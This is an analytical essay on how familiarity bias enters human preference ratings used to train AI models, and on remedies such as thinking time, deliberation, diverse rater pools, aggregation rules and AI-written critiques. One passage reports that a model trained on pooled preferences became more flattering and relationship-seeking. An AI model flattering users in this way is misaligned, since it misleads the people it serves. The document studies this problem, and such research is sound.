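The longest-running research on thinking time comes from surveys that ask what people would pay for something. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011) review this research and add their own experiments in *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”*.

In 1992 Dale Whittington and colleagues described water services to people in Anambra State, Nigeria. Half of them said immediately what they would pay, and the other half had a night to think. Those who had the night offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections. A later study in Ghana found no robust effect from giving people time to think. In the Philippines, time to think reduced people's bids for better sanitation and stopped the first price they heard from influencing those bids.

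Cook and colleagues studied demand for new cholera and typhoid vaccines in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam between 2002 and 2006. The vaccines were generally not on sale there, so most people had never decided whether to buy one. People given a night to think offered on average about 41% less for their own vaccine and 28% less for their household's than people who were not. In Vietnam, people chose between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither, and those with more time chose "neither" more often in 16 of 18 tasks. Some of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, but the effect of time was significant in every model that controlled for people's other characteristics.

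Choices in these studies therefore moved away from the unfamiliar option, and they also became somewhat more consistent. In Vietnam, 22 of 200 people without extra time contradicted themselves at some point, compared with 14 of 200 who had it, a difference of borderline statistical significance even on a one-sided test. In Kolkata, 86% of people with extra time were very certain of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those without it, but the extra time did not significantly affect certainty about the typhoid vaccine.

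Part of the fall in demand probably won't carry over to AI ratings. People may have remembered overnight what else they needed to buy, but a rater doesn't have to pay for the time bank they prefer. Cook and colleagues also suggest that time may weaken people's wish to please an interviewer and the appeal of a product they have just heard described for half an hour. A rater could likewise find a time bank exciting at first and think of the night shifts later. If more time leads raters to replace that excitement with a reasoned objection, F's share will rise without any increase in bias.

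It is also unclear how people used the night. The median person spent 20 minutes on the decision, and 69% talked to their spouse. Those who had discussed it with someone tended to want more vaccines than those who had only thought about it, although the differences were mostly not statistically significant. The effect of time in these studies may therefore combine a negative effect of reflection with a positive effect of conversation.

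Other experiments found gains in consistency. *Giving respondents “time to think” reduces response randomness* (Börger and Cook, 2016) found them in repeated choices about coastal and marine environments. In *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health*, a choice experiment about disease risks and prevention, people with time to think also chose more consistently. Of the 267 people in that group, 92% reportedly used the time, mostly to read the information they had received. The extra time also changed which features of the scenarios mattered most to them, so it did more than reduce noise. In terms of the formula, time to think raised $\lambda$ in these studies, which would help F if $f$ stayed the same.

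Extra time may be more useful for reducing the effect of a default. Dinner and colleagues found no link between decision time and choosing the default, but participants set their own pace, and slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways. In *The limits of defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín report from four experiments and a meta-analysis that defaults had a larger effect when decision times were short and little or no effect when they were longer. For AI ratings, a form with no preselected answer removes the default without the need for extra time.

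### Practice rounds

Practice might help raters discover what they want. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, compared three theories: that people already have well-formed preferences, that they discover them through repetition and experience, and that they stay consistent with an arbitrary starting point. Their survey used a common format in which people accept or reject one price and then a second, and the first price usually influences the second answer. With repetition and learning, this influence disappeared and answers came closer to what economic theory predicts, which supports the discovery theory.

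People's answers became more consistent, and in this case practice removed one outside influence, but this doesn't show that their preferences shifted toward unfamiliar goods. The effect of an arbitrary price is also easier to overcome than the effect of a lifetime of hearing about care homes, because practice exposes people to many prices but teaches them nothing new about elder care.

Raters can also tire as they practice. Boxall and colleagues found that people chose the current situation more often as their survey went on. A rater who practices on ten pairs about elder care may understand the tenth better than the first, or may have started to skim by then. Repeating a few early pairs at the end would help a developer tell which has happened.

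### Simulated experience

Companies face a similar problem when they ask people about a product that doesn't exist yet. In the early 1990s, a group at MIT tried to solve it with information acceleration, a method that uses a computer to give people in about an hour the information they might otherwise pick up over months. *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products* (Urban, Weinberg and Hauser, 1994) applied the method to an electric car.

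Researchers interviewed 587 people in Los Angeles in 1991, of whom 284 explored an electric car. These participants read news stories set in the mid-1990s, then walked around a virtual showroom and questioned a salesperson on video. They could also look at advertisements, read a magazine review and hear from actors playing other drivers, in any order and for as long as they liked. The actors gave mostly positive opinions to half the participants and negative ones to the rest. At the end, the participants drove an ordinary car converted to electric power.

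Participants put their chance of buying the electric car at 53% on average, while another group put its chance of buying a Toyota Celica at 39%. The researchers had excluded anyone who rejected the idea of an electric car, and they report no figure for interest in it before the simulation, so these results don't show that the simulation increased it.

Part of the experiment shows how background information can influence a choice. Two groups considered the same gasoline car, a high-mileage Geo Metro. One group first saw the news stories about the future, including reports on pollution, and the other saw material about 1991. The estimated chance of buying was about 26% higher in the first group (0.19 against 0.15, after an adjustment for overstatement). The researchers couldn't tell whether people had understood future conditions better or had responded to a hint. The company's managers assumed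 that about half of the increase was artificial. A briefing on elder care that opened with a shortage of nurses could affect ratings of the time bank in the same way, even if every fact in it were true.

*Validation and Lessons from the Field* (Urban, Hauser and colleagues, 1995) measures change more directly. Doctors and technicians from 37 medical practices explored a new machine for testing blood in the office. Their estimated chance of buying it fell between the first source of information and the last, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. Again, fuller information didn't clearly favor the new option. Urban and colleagues take the result as a warning that people may be too optimistic after seeing only a short description, which is all a rater normally sees.

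For elder care, a simulation might let raters follow one person through a week in a care home and a week under a time bank. They could see who comes when the person falls at 3 a.m., and what happens when a volunteer is ill. This would help raters who can't picture how a time bank works, but the added exposure can itself make them like time banks more.

A comparison group could separate the effect of exposure from the effect of information. Some raters would see the full simulation, and others would see "time bank" mentioned just as often in neutral text that doesn't explain it. Suppose F wins 59% of the time with no preparation, 56% after the neutral mentions and 50% after the simulation. Exposure would account for three of the nine points and information for the other six. The three points may partly offset the advantage care homes have from lifelong exposure, but raters wouldn't have learned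 anything that justified the change.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had a good chance to consider it. It combines information, time and discussion in a fixed sequence:

1. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire.
2. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. People with opposing views check the text for balance beforehand.
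3. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A trained moderator gives everyone a chance to speak and doesn't take sides.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which experts with different views answer in front of all the participants.
5. Everyone answers the original questionnaire again in private.

A separate control group can answer both questionnaires without attending, so that researchers can rule out changes caused by the news.

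In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered just over 500 registered voters in Texas for America in One Room and compared them with a control group of more than 800. Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group changed much less.

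The bond proposal was probably new to many participants, so here discussion lowered support for an unfamiliar idea. Earlier polls in Texas had the opposite result. Eight electricity companies held deliberative polls with their customers between 1996 and 1998, when the state had little wind power. The share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Discussion seems to raise support for some unfamiliar proposals and lower it for others, presumably depending on how well they stand up to questions. A developer should want this, but it means that a change in the vote for U can't by itself show whether bias has fallen.

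Discussion may lead raters to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard others give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line repeated it about a third of the time. Raters who discuss elder care may likewise go along with whoever is most confident, and care homes have an advantage if more people can speak about them from experience. The private questionnaire at the end removes the need to agree in public, but raters may already have been persuaded for poor reasons by then.

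Discussion can also make groups more extreme. In a 2005 experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate policy and other issues in separate groups. Boulder's groups generally became more liberal and those in Colorado Springs more conservative. Supporters of deliberative polls reply that their groups mix people with different views and use moderators and balanced materials. Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 such polls and found that groups did not routinely become more extreme or more uniform, and that advantaged members did not routinely dominate. This addresses political polarization better than familiarity bias, because a group can include every political view and still contain nobody who has belonged to a time bank.

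Briefing materials are harder to defend. Urban and colleagues wrote a simulated magazine review of a new camera before its launch, but *Consumer Reports* later published a much less favorable one. In a small test with 42 people, those who read the real review were only 26% as likely to say they would visit a store as those who read the simulated one. Wrongly predicting what one article would say could outweigh much of the rest of the simulation.

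Opposing experts can catch some of these errors, but balance is difficult when the evidence is uneven. Researchers have studied care homes for decades and time banks far less. Giving both the same space in a briefing means padding one or cutting the other, but allocating space by the volume of research makes care homes look better supported just because they are common. Perhaps the best compromise is to answer the same practical questions about each, such as who provides care at night and what happens when demand rises, and to write "unknown" where nobody has measured the answer.

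Discussion also makes judgments less independent, because everyone in a group hears the same arguments. If $n$ raters sit in groups of $m$, and the correlation between the judgments of two members of the same group is $\rho$, their votes are worth about as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 raters in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 53. A developer who treats them as 100 separate votes will be too confident in the result.

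### From public discussion to AI systems

AI companies have used related methods since 2023, mainly to decide on general rules. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants proposed statements and voted on them through Polis, an online tool that doesn't let people reply to one another, so they didn't discuss the statements. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

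Meta's community forums came closer to a deliberative poll. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants read briefings, met in small online groups and questioned experts about how chatbots should behave. Meta held a second forum in other countries in 2024.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, uses AI in the discussion itself. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select one. Members then criticize the selected statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, a statement that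 everyone can accept may still reflect familiarity bias. If nobody in the group knows what a time bank is, for example, they may agree most easily on care homes.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare responses to contested prompts, and it revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants rated the responses individually, without group discussion. That same year, Stanford's lab organized a discussion forum on AI agents with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, which extended Meta's approach to the wider industry.

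These projects have mostly produced rules, opinions about policy or shared statements. None seems to have compared ratings of the same preference pairs before and after discussion to see whether familiar responses lost their advantage. A rule such as "consider unconventional solutions" may also do little if the AI judge applying it is itself biased toward typical text.

### What the extra time costs

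If a rater earns $20 an hour and takes four minutes to compare F and U, each judgment costs $1.33. Adding 20 minutes of paid thinking, about the median in the vaccine studies, raises the cost to $8. If the rater instead spends an hour in a discussion group of ten, led by a moderator who earns $40 an hour, the cost is about $25.

Preparation takes less time per pair if raters apply what they learn to many pairs. The table covers hypothetical raters who each prepare once and then judge either one pair or thirty pairs about elder care. It excludes recruitment and writing the briefings.

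| Preparation | Cost per judgment, one pair | Cost per judgment, thirty pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 20 minutes of thinking | $8.00 | $1.56 |
| One-hour moderated discussion | $25.33 | $2.13 |

If raters compare thirty pairs after a discussion, the process costs 60% more than ordinary rating instead of nineteen times as much. But a general chatbot has to answer questions about thousands of subjects, and preparation on elder care won't help a rater compare two proposals for school buses. The saving is therefore most realistic for a developer collecting data on a few policy areas.

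Simulations cost far more to prepare. Urban and colleagues put information acceleration at $100,000 to $750,000 per application in the mid-1990s. Spread over 10,000 judgments, even the lowest figure would add $10 to each. Much of that money paid for realistic video and programming, which AI tools could now make cheaper. Someone would still have to check that the simulated week under a time bank was fair.

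Retesting raters is cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At their assumed price of $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer could use the results to find the subjects on which raters most often change their answers, and pay for information or discussion only on those subjects. This would miss subjects on which raters are consistently biased, so the developer should also give raters information or discussion before they judge a random sample of the other pairs, and check whether their choices change.

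## Diversifying the rater pool and combining its judgments

A developer can recruit raters who are familiar with different things instead of trying to change how each rater thinks. If some raters have relatives in care homes and others have earned credits in a time bank, their biases may partly cancel out. This works only for biases that differ between people, and a majority vote or a quality check can reintroduce the bias that diverse recruiting removed.

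### Shared and group-specific familiarity

Splitting the familiarity bias $f$ into two parts shows what recruitment can achieve. Let $c$ be the part that all raters share, and let $g_j$ be the part particular to group $j$, measured from the average of all groups. For a rater in group $j$,

$$\ln\frac{P_j(F)}{P_j(U)} = \Delta q + c + g_j$$

Suppose the responses are equally good, $c$ is 0.25, and there are two groups of equal size with $g$ at +0.3 and −0.3. The log-odds are then 0.55 in the first group and −0.05 in the second, so F wins 63% of the time in the first and 49% in the second. In a pool drawn equally from both, F wins 56% of the time, the same as if only the shared part $c$ were present. Recruiting both groups instead of only the first therefore removes 7 of the 13 points above an even split. The other 6 points come from $c$, so adding more groups would not remove them.

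The second group's members share everyone's bias toward care homes, and their figure is 49% only because their experience of time banks happens to offset it.

Raters recruited from a single online platform may still share much of their bias. People who do small paid tasks online tend to be at ease with computers, and they may read much the same websites. If this gives them a common leaning, balancing raters by age or country within the platform won't remove it, even if people outside the platform don't have it.

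### What studies of diverse pools have found

PRISM, one of the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues tested for consistency, was an early attempt at a diverse rater pool. In 2023 its creators recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Each person wrote prompts and rated up to four chatbot responses to each. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but that the sample as a whole leaned toward White, Western and English-speaking people.

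Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM has only one rater per prompt and can't be used to compare how two groups judge the same pair. DICES, another dataset from 2023, has several raters per conversation but covers only safety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and colleagues who estimated $\alpha$) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset meant to fill this gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

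The same researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from those five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, two of the responses expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a third was balanced. Preferences varied widely within every country, so recruiting from many countries is neither necessary nor sufficient for a varied pool.

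In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments of every item for 50 open-ended prompts. Raters often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the answer options. Even with 25 votes, the margin of error for one pair is about 20 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish F's 56% from an even split.

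*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest comparison of groups. It covered 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Magistral Medium, for example, ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

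Familiarity could well differ between age groups, since older people have probably had more experience of care homes, but the study didn't measure it. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have wanted different things from the chatbots. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so a small difference could move a model several places in the ranking. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that samples matter.

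Some preferences seem to be common to nearly everyone, and a diverse pool can't cancel those. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed 29,347 PRISM ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with other measured features held fixed. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on PRISM's pooled preferences and invited 530 of the participants back two years later to try it. The participants preferred it to a generic model, but the training had also made it wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Pooling people from 75 countries did not cancel the appeal of flattery. The appeal of well-known ideas could survive pooling too, although neither study tested this.

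### What demographic quotas can do

Developers often balance a rater pool by age, gender, ethnicity and country because these traits are easy to ask about, but the traits do little to predict how a particular person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models to predict individual people's ratings. Adding each person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, while training on the person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of English and Spanish tweets, likewise found that raters' demographics mattered much less than the tweet's content.

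A person's past ratings help less when there are few of them. The median participant in PRISM held six conversations. Using that dataset, Chen and colleagues found that personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general raised it by 1.11 points. Kirk and colleagues found that a model tuned to each returning participant did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's preferences.

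The makeup of a pool can still matter, because a trait can shift the pool's average noticeably while barely helping to predict any one rater's choice. In the worked case, F's share differs by more than 14 points between the two groups. Yet someone who guesses F for every rater is right 56% of the time, and switching the guess to U for the second group raises that only to 57%.

Recruiting raters by what they are familiar with works much better than relying on demographic quotas. If one person in a hundred has belonged to a time bank, a demographically representative pool of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including nobody who has. A developer could instead ask applicants whether they or a close relative have lived in a care home or used a time bank, and recruit enough people with and without each experience to compare their choices.

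### Experts and lay raters

Raters can also differ in expertise. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American writing programs to produce short excerpts in the style of acclaimed authors, and gave three AI models the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

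When the AI models worked only from instructions and sample passages, trained writers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. These percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which are the squares of the ordinary odds, judging by the probabilities the paper gives for a later comparison. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts, trained writers 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

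In the original comparison, trained writers tended to reject excerpts that detection software recognized as AI-written, while general readers didn't mark them down. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the trained writers' tendency. Clichés are highly familiar wording, so this is some evidence that trained writers are less attached to familiar wording.

The two groups may also be attached to different conventions. People with the same training as the judges wrote the human excerpts, and the fine-tuned AI whose writing the judges came to prefer imitated prize-winning authors many of them had probably read. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need good writing in a style that is new to both groups.

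Research funding offers evidence about new ideas rather than new wording. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 proposals about endocrine disease to 142 researchers at an American medical school. Each researcher scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. A librarian described every proposal with standard keywords, and the study measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier publication.

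The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, once the analysis controlled for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. Without those controls, the difference was only 0.25 points and not significant. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and among less novel proposals a little extra novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

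Knowing the field did not clearly make reviewers more or less hostile to novelty. The estimated difference was small and not significant, but too imprecise to rule out a large one. So the study gives no reason to expect experts to correct a bias against new ideas.

It did find that reviewers were harsher about research close to their own. The same proposal scored about 0.9 points lower with the closest reviewers than with the most distant. The researchers attribute this to experts noticing more of a proposal's faults. If this carries over to elder care, managers of care homes would find more wrong with F, and organizers of time banks would find more wrong with U. Recruiting time-bank organizers might then lower U's share, perhaps for good reasons that lay raters had missed. A developer should therefore recruit experts on both arrangements, because an arrangement judged only by lay people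 would look better than it is.

### Votes and filters that restore the bias

Suppose the developer recruits equally from both groups, so that each vote has a 56% chance of going to F. Collecting several votes per pair and keeping only the majority's choice increases the bias, because the majority is more likely to choose F than a single rater is. The table shows what a reward model would learn from many such pairs if the raters were independent.

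| Raters per pair | F wins the vote | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 25 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 101 | 89% | 2.1 |

If every vote went into training as a separate label, the gap would stay at 0.24 whatever the number of raters.

Filtering out raters who often disagree with the majority can undo the effect of recruiting a more diverse pool. If each rater judges 100 pairs like this one and the majority chooses F every time, dismissing anyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than 55 pairs removes about 3% of the first group and 87% of the second. Among the remaining raters, F wins 62% of the time, almost as often as if the developer had never recruited the second group.

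Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers also remove or downweight items on which raters disagree. These items are likely to include pairs that divide people with different experience. If raters disagree only because they read a word such as "helpful" differently, the developer should clarify the question, because deleting the pair or the rater would hide the problem.

Answer-key questions pose a similar risk. A vendor can mix in pairs with a preset answer and remove raters who miss too many. This is reasonable when one response contains an arithmetic error. But if the key marks care homes as the right answer because its writer found time banks odd, the check removes raters for preferring U. Screening raters by their past work can have a similar effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues accepted general readers only if Prolific's clients had approved all of their earlier tasks, which favors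 careful people but may also favor people who give the expected answer.

Screening raters for effort is safer than screening them for their opinions. Petrova and colleagues had an AI model flag one-word messages, repeated pasting and similar signs of carelessness, and removed participants after three warnings (fewer than 1.6% of them). A developer can also ask a factual question about the text, such as who provides care at night under each proposal. A careful rater will answer it correctly whichever response they prefer.

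### When one reward model serves everyone

Even if the developer keeps every vote, a single reward model gives each response only one score. Those scores can show F's 0.24 lead over U, but not the second group's slight preference for U. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and AI judges followed average human ratings less closely when raters disagreed or when responses were of similar quality. Part of that drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when items have similar average ratings.

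Training can then turn a narrow lead into near-total dominance, as the formula for $\gamma$ showed. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case in which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. A model that only maximizes reward will always write the first. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this, because it pulls the model toward the starting model's habits instead of toward the raters' split. This distortion occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

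Their alternative, preference matching, replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for varied output. The bonus for a response is $-\ln \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives it. The reasoning that led to $\gamma$ now gives

$$r(F) - \ln \pi(F) = r(U) - \ln \pi(U)$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(U)} = e^{r(F) - r(U)}$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry odds. With a gap of 0.24, the model would write F 56% of the time and U 44%, the same split as the raters. In practice the method has to consider only responses that resemble natural language, because a bonus for variety would otherwise also reward nonsense. In tests on two small models, the method reduced a measure of the mismatch between the AI's output and the reward model by 29% and 41%.

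Preference matching keeps U from disappearing, but it reproduces the raters' bias exactly, including the 6 points that come from shared familiarity. It is also the wrong goal when some answers are mistaken. If a fifth of raters prefer a response containing a false claim, few developers would want the model to make that claim a fifth of the time.

### Other ways to combine disagreeing raters

Developers can also use models that predict each group's or each person's ratings separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several of these models. One of them, jury learning, uses the text and the rater's identity and demographic group to predict that rater's score. A developer can then choose a jury of raters and combine their predicted scores.

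In the worked case, a jury with 9% of its members from the first group and 91% from the second would split evenly between F and U. But the developer could choose those proportions only by knowing in advance that the responses were equally good. Otherwise, the choice of jury replaces the raters' leaning with the developer's.

Serving each user with a model of their own group would bring back the familiarity bias that a mixed pool had canceled. Users from the first group, for example, would get a model that favors care homes at 63%. Such a model may also treat the group's members as more similar than they are. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found this tendency in language models that were given a demographic profile. Adding several rounds of dialogue with the person reduced it in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 but hardly changed it in one Qwen model.

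Changing the voting rule doesn't necessarily help U either. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) builds on a rule that can choose an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it by majority. The rule can give several options a chance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But with only two options, it always picks the majority's favorite.

Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule in 2004 in which each rater chooses a response and predicts what share of the other raters will choose it. A choice scores higher if it is more common than raters predicted. Suppose raters predict that 70% will choose the familiar response, F, over the unfamiliar one, U, but only 56% do. The score for choosing F is $\ln(0.56/0.70)$, about −0.22, and the score for choosing U is $\ln(0.44/0.30)$, about 0.38. U is the surprisingly common answer, although most raters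 chose F.

Prelec wanted to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Later work used the same idea to find correct answers to factual questions, because an informed minority often knows what the uninformed majority believes. For elder care, a similar pattern could mean that people who understand time banks expect others to reject them. It could also mean that everyone overestimates how conventional other people are, which would not be evidence for or against time banks. A rater who honestly prefers F because it is familiar will still report F. The rule is therefore better for finding pairs to review than for deciding which response is better. Nobody seems to have tested it on familiarity bias in preference pairs.

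### Options that never reach the raters

Even a perfectly unbiased pool can't express a preference for a time bank if no response proposes one. When a model writes $n$ candidates independently and proposes a time bank with probability $p$, the chance that at least one candidate does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 3,000, roughly the value in the earlier typicality example, and each prompt has four candidates, a time bank appears in about one set in 750.

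Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured a similar gap for values. They had 21 models answer the survey prompts, and an AI judge placed each answer on the same scales as the hand-prepared responses. In English, nearly all of the models favored both secular reasoning and self-expression, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences. Sets of four independently generated responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed economic and physical security 30% of the time.

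Researchers disagree about how uniform model output is in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when their ideas differ, and that nobody collected human answers for comparison. They still found more similarity than sharing a prompt explains. Their criticism also doesn't affect the human ratings in *Artificial Hivemind*.

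Their data illustrate the problem for preference collection. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Four candidates drawn at random from these responses would all mention a river about 42% of the time. Other responses compared time to a glacier, a candle or a calligrapher, so the models could produce alternatives without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the output more varied.

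Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, is less reliable. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. They had more success with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They did this simply by asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values". Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of sets instead of 15%, and security-minded ones in 53% instead of 30%.

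Wider candidate sets also helped models learn preferences. The researchers trained models to favor each of four values, using PRISM's prompts with different sets of candidates. With independently generated candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred responses and graded the results, so the experiment shows that wider sets make preferences learnable, but it doesn't show what human raters would have chosen.

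A prompt that requests diverse values may still produce four versions of a care home, such as a religious one and a secular one. For elder care, the prompt should specify different arrangements, such as residential care, paid home visits, exchanges of help between neighbors (time banks) and cash for relatives. The model may have little information about the less common arrangements and describe them vaguely, which would give raters good reason to reject them. Someone who has run a time bank could supply practical details, including who provides care at night. The model could then write every candidate at the same length and in the same style.

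## AI-written critiques as an aid to raters

A developer can recruit some raters who have used a time bank and can evaluate one, but most raters will still first learn of the idea from the responses they are comparing. An AI model could help them by writing critiques that list the strengths and faults of each response, which the rater reads before choosing.

A critique is meant to make the unfamiliar option easier to evaluate. A rater who can't picture how a time bank works might learn from it that response U leaves out who covers the night shifts, and that response F leaves out what a place in a care home costs. Unlike a list of the rater's own reasons, a critique can add knowledge, but it can also sway the rater toward the preferences of the model that wrote it.

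Suppose the responses are equally good and the familiarity bias $f$ is 0.35, so F wins 59% of the time. A clear critique cuts $f$ to 0.15. Raters also move a fraction $w$ of the way toward the critic's own leaning, $t$, measured on the same log-odds scale. The log-odds that F wins are then

$$(1 - w)\times 0.15 + w\,t$$

If the critic leans toward F with $t = 0.6$, F wins 54% of the time when raters use only the information in the critique ($w = 0$) and 65% when they fully adopt the critic's view ($w = 1$). At $w = 0.5$, F wins 59% of the time, so the critique doesn't reduce the bias. Adding raters wouldn't help, because they all read critiques from the same critic.

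AI-written critiques began as a way to find errors. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, and people who read the critiques noticed more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for code with a model called CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Neither project dealt with a choice like the one between care homes and a time bank, where people can agree on every fault and still disagree about which option is better.

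### Raters who repeat the model's errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help with no help. Their 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, raters judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Every item had a reference answer. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

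In one kind of help, which resembles a critique, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers with a short rationale for each, and the rater made the final choice. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's ranking and confidence to discourage raters from simply following its top-ranked answer. In the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers and had to supply the rest.

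Raters' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Where the models were right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. The table converts these rates into correct answers per 1,000 items.

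| Condition | Correct where the model was right | Correct where the model was wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| Sonnet's suggestions | 545 of 653 | 72 of 347 | 617 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

The middle columns show that the critiques made raters more like the model, which helped in some ways and hurt in others. A developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that the critiques were roughly neutral.

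Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the preference pairs. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so its rationale for the wrong answer may have persuaded them. People and models may also tend to pick the same wrong answers.

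These comparisons between conditions don't identify the causal effect of the help, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. The advice raters saw could also differ from the answers the models gave when working alone. The fall of about 15 points appeared with both models and on the same items, so a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

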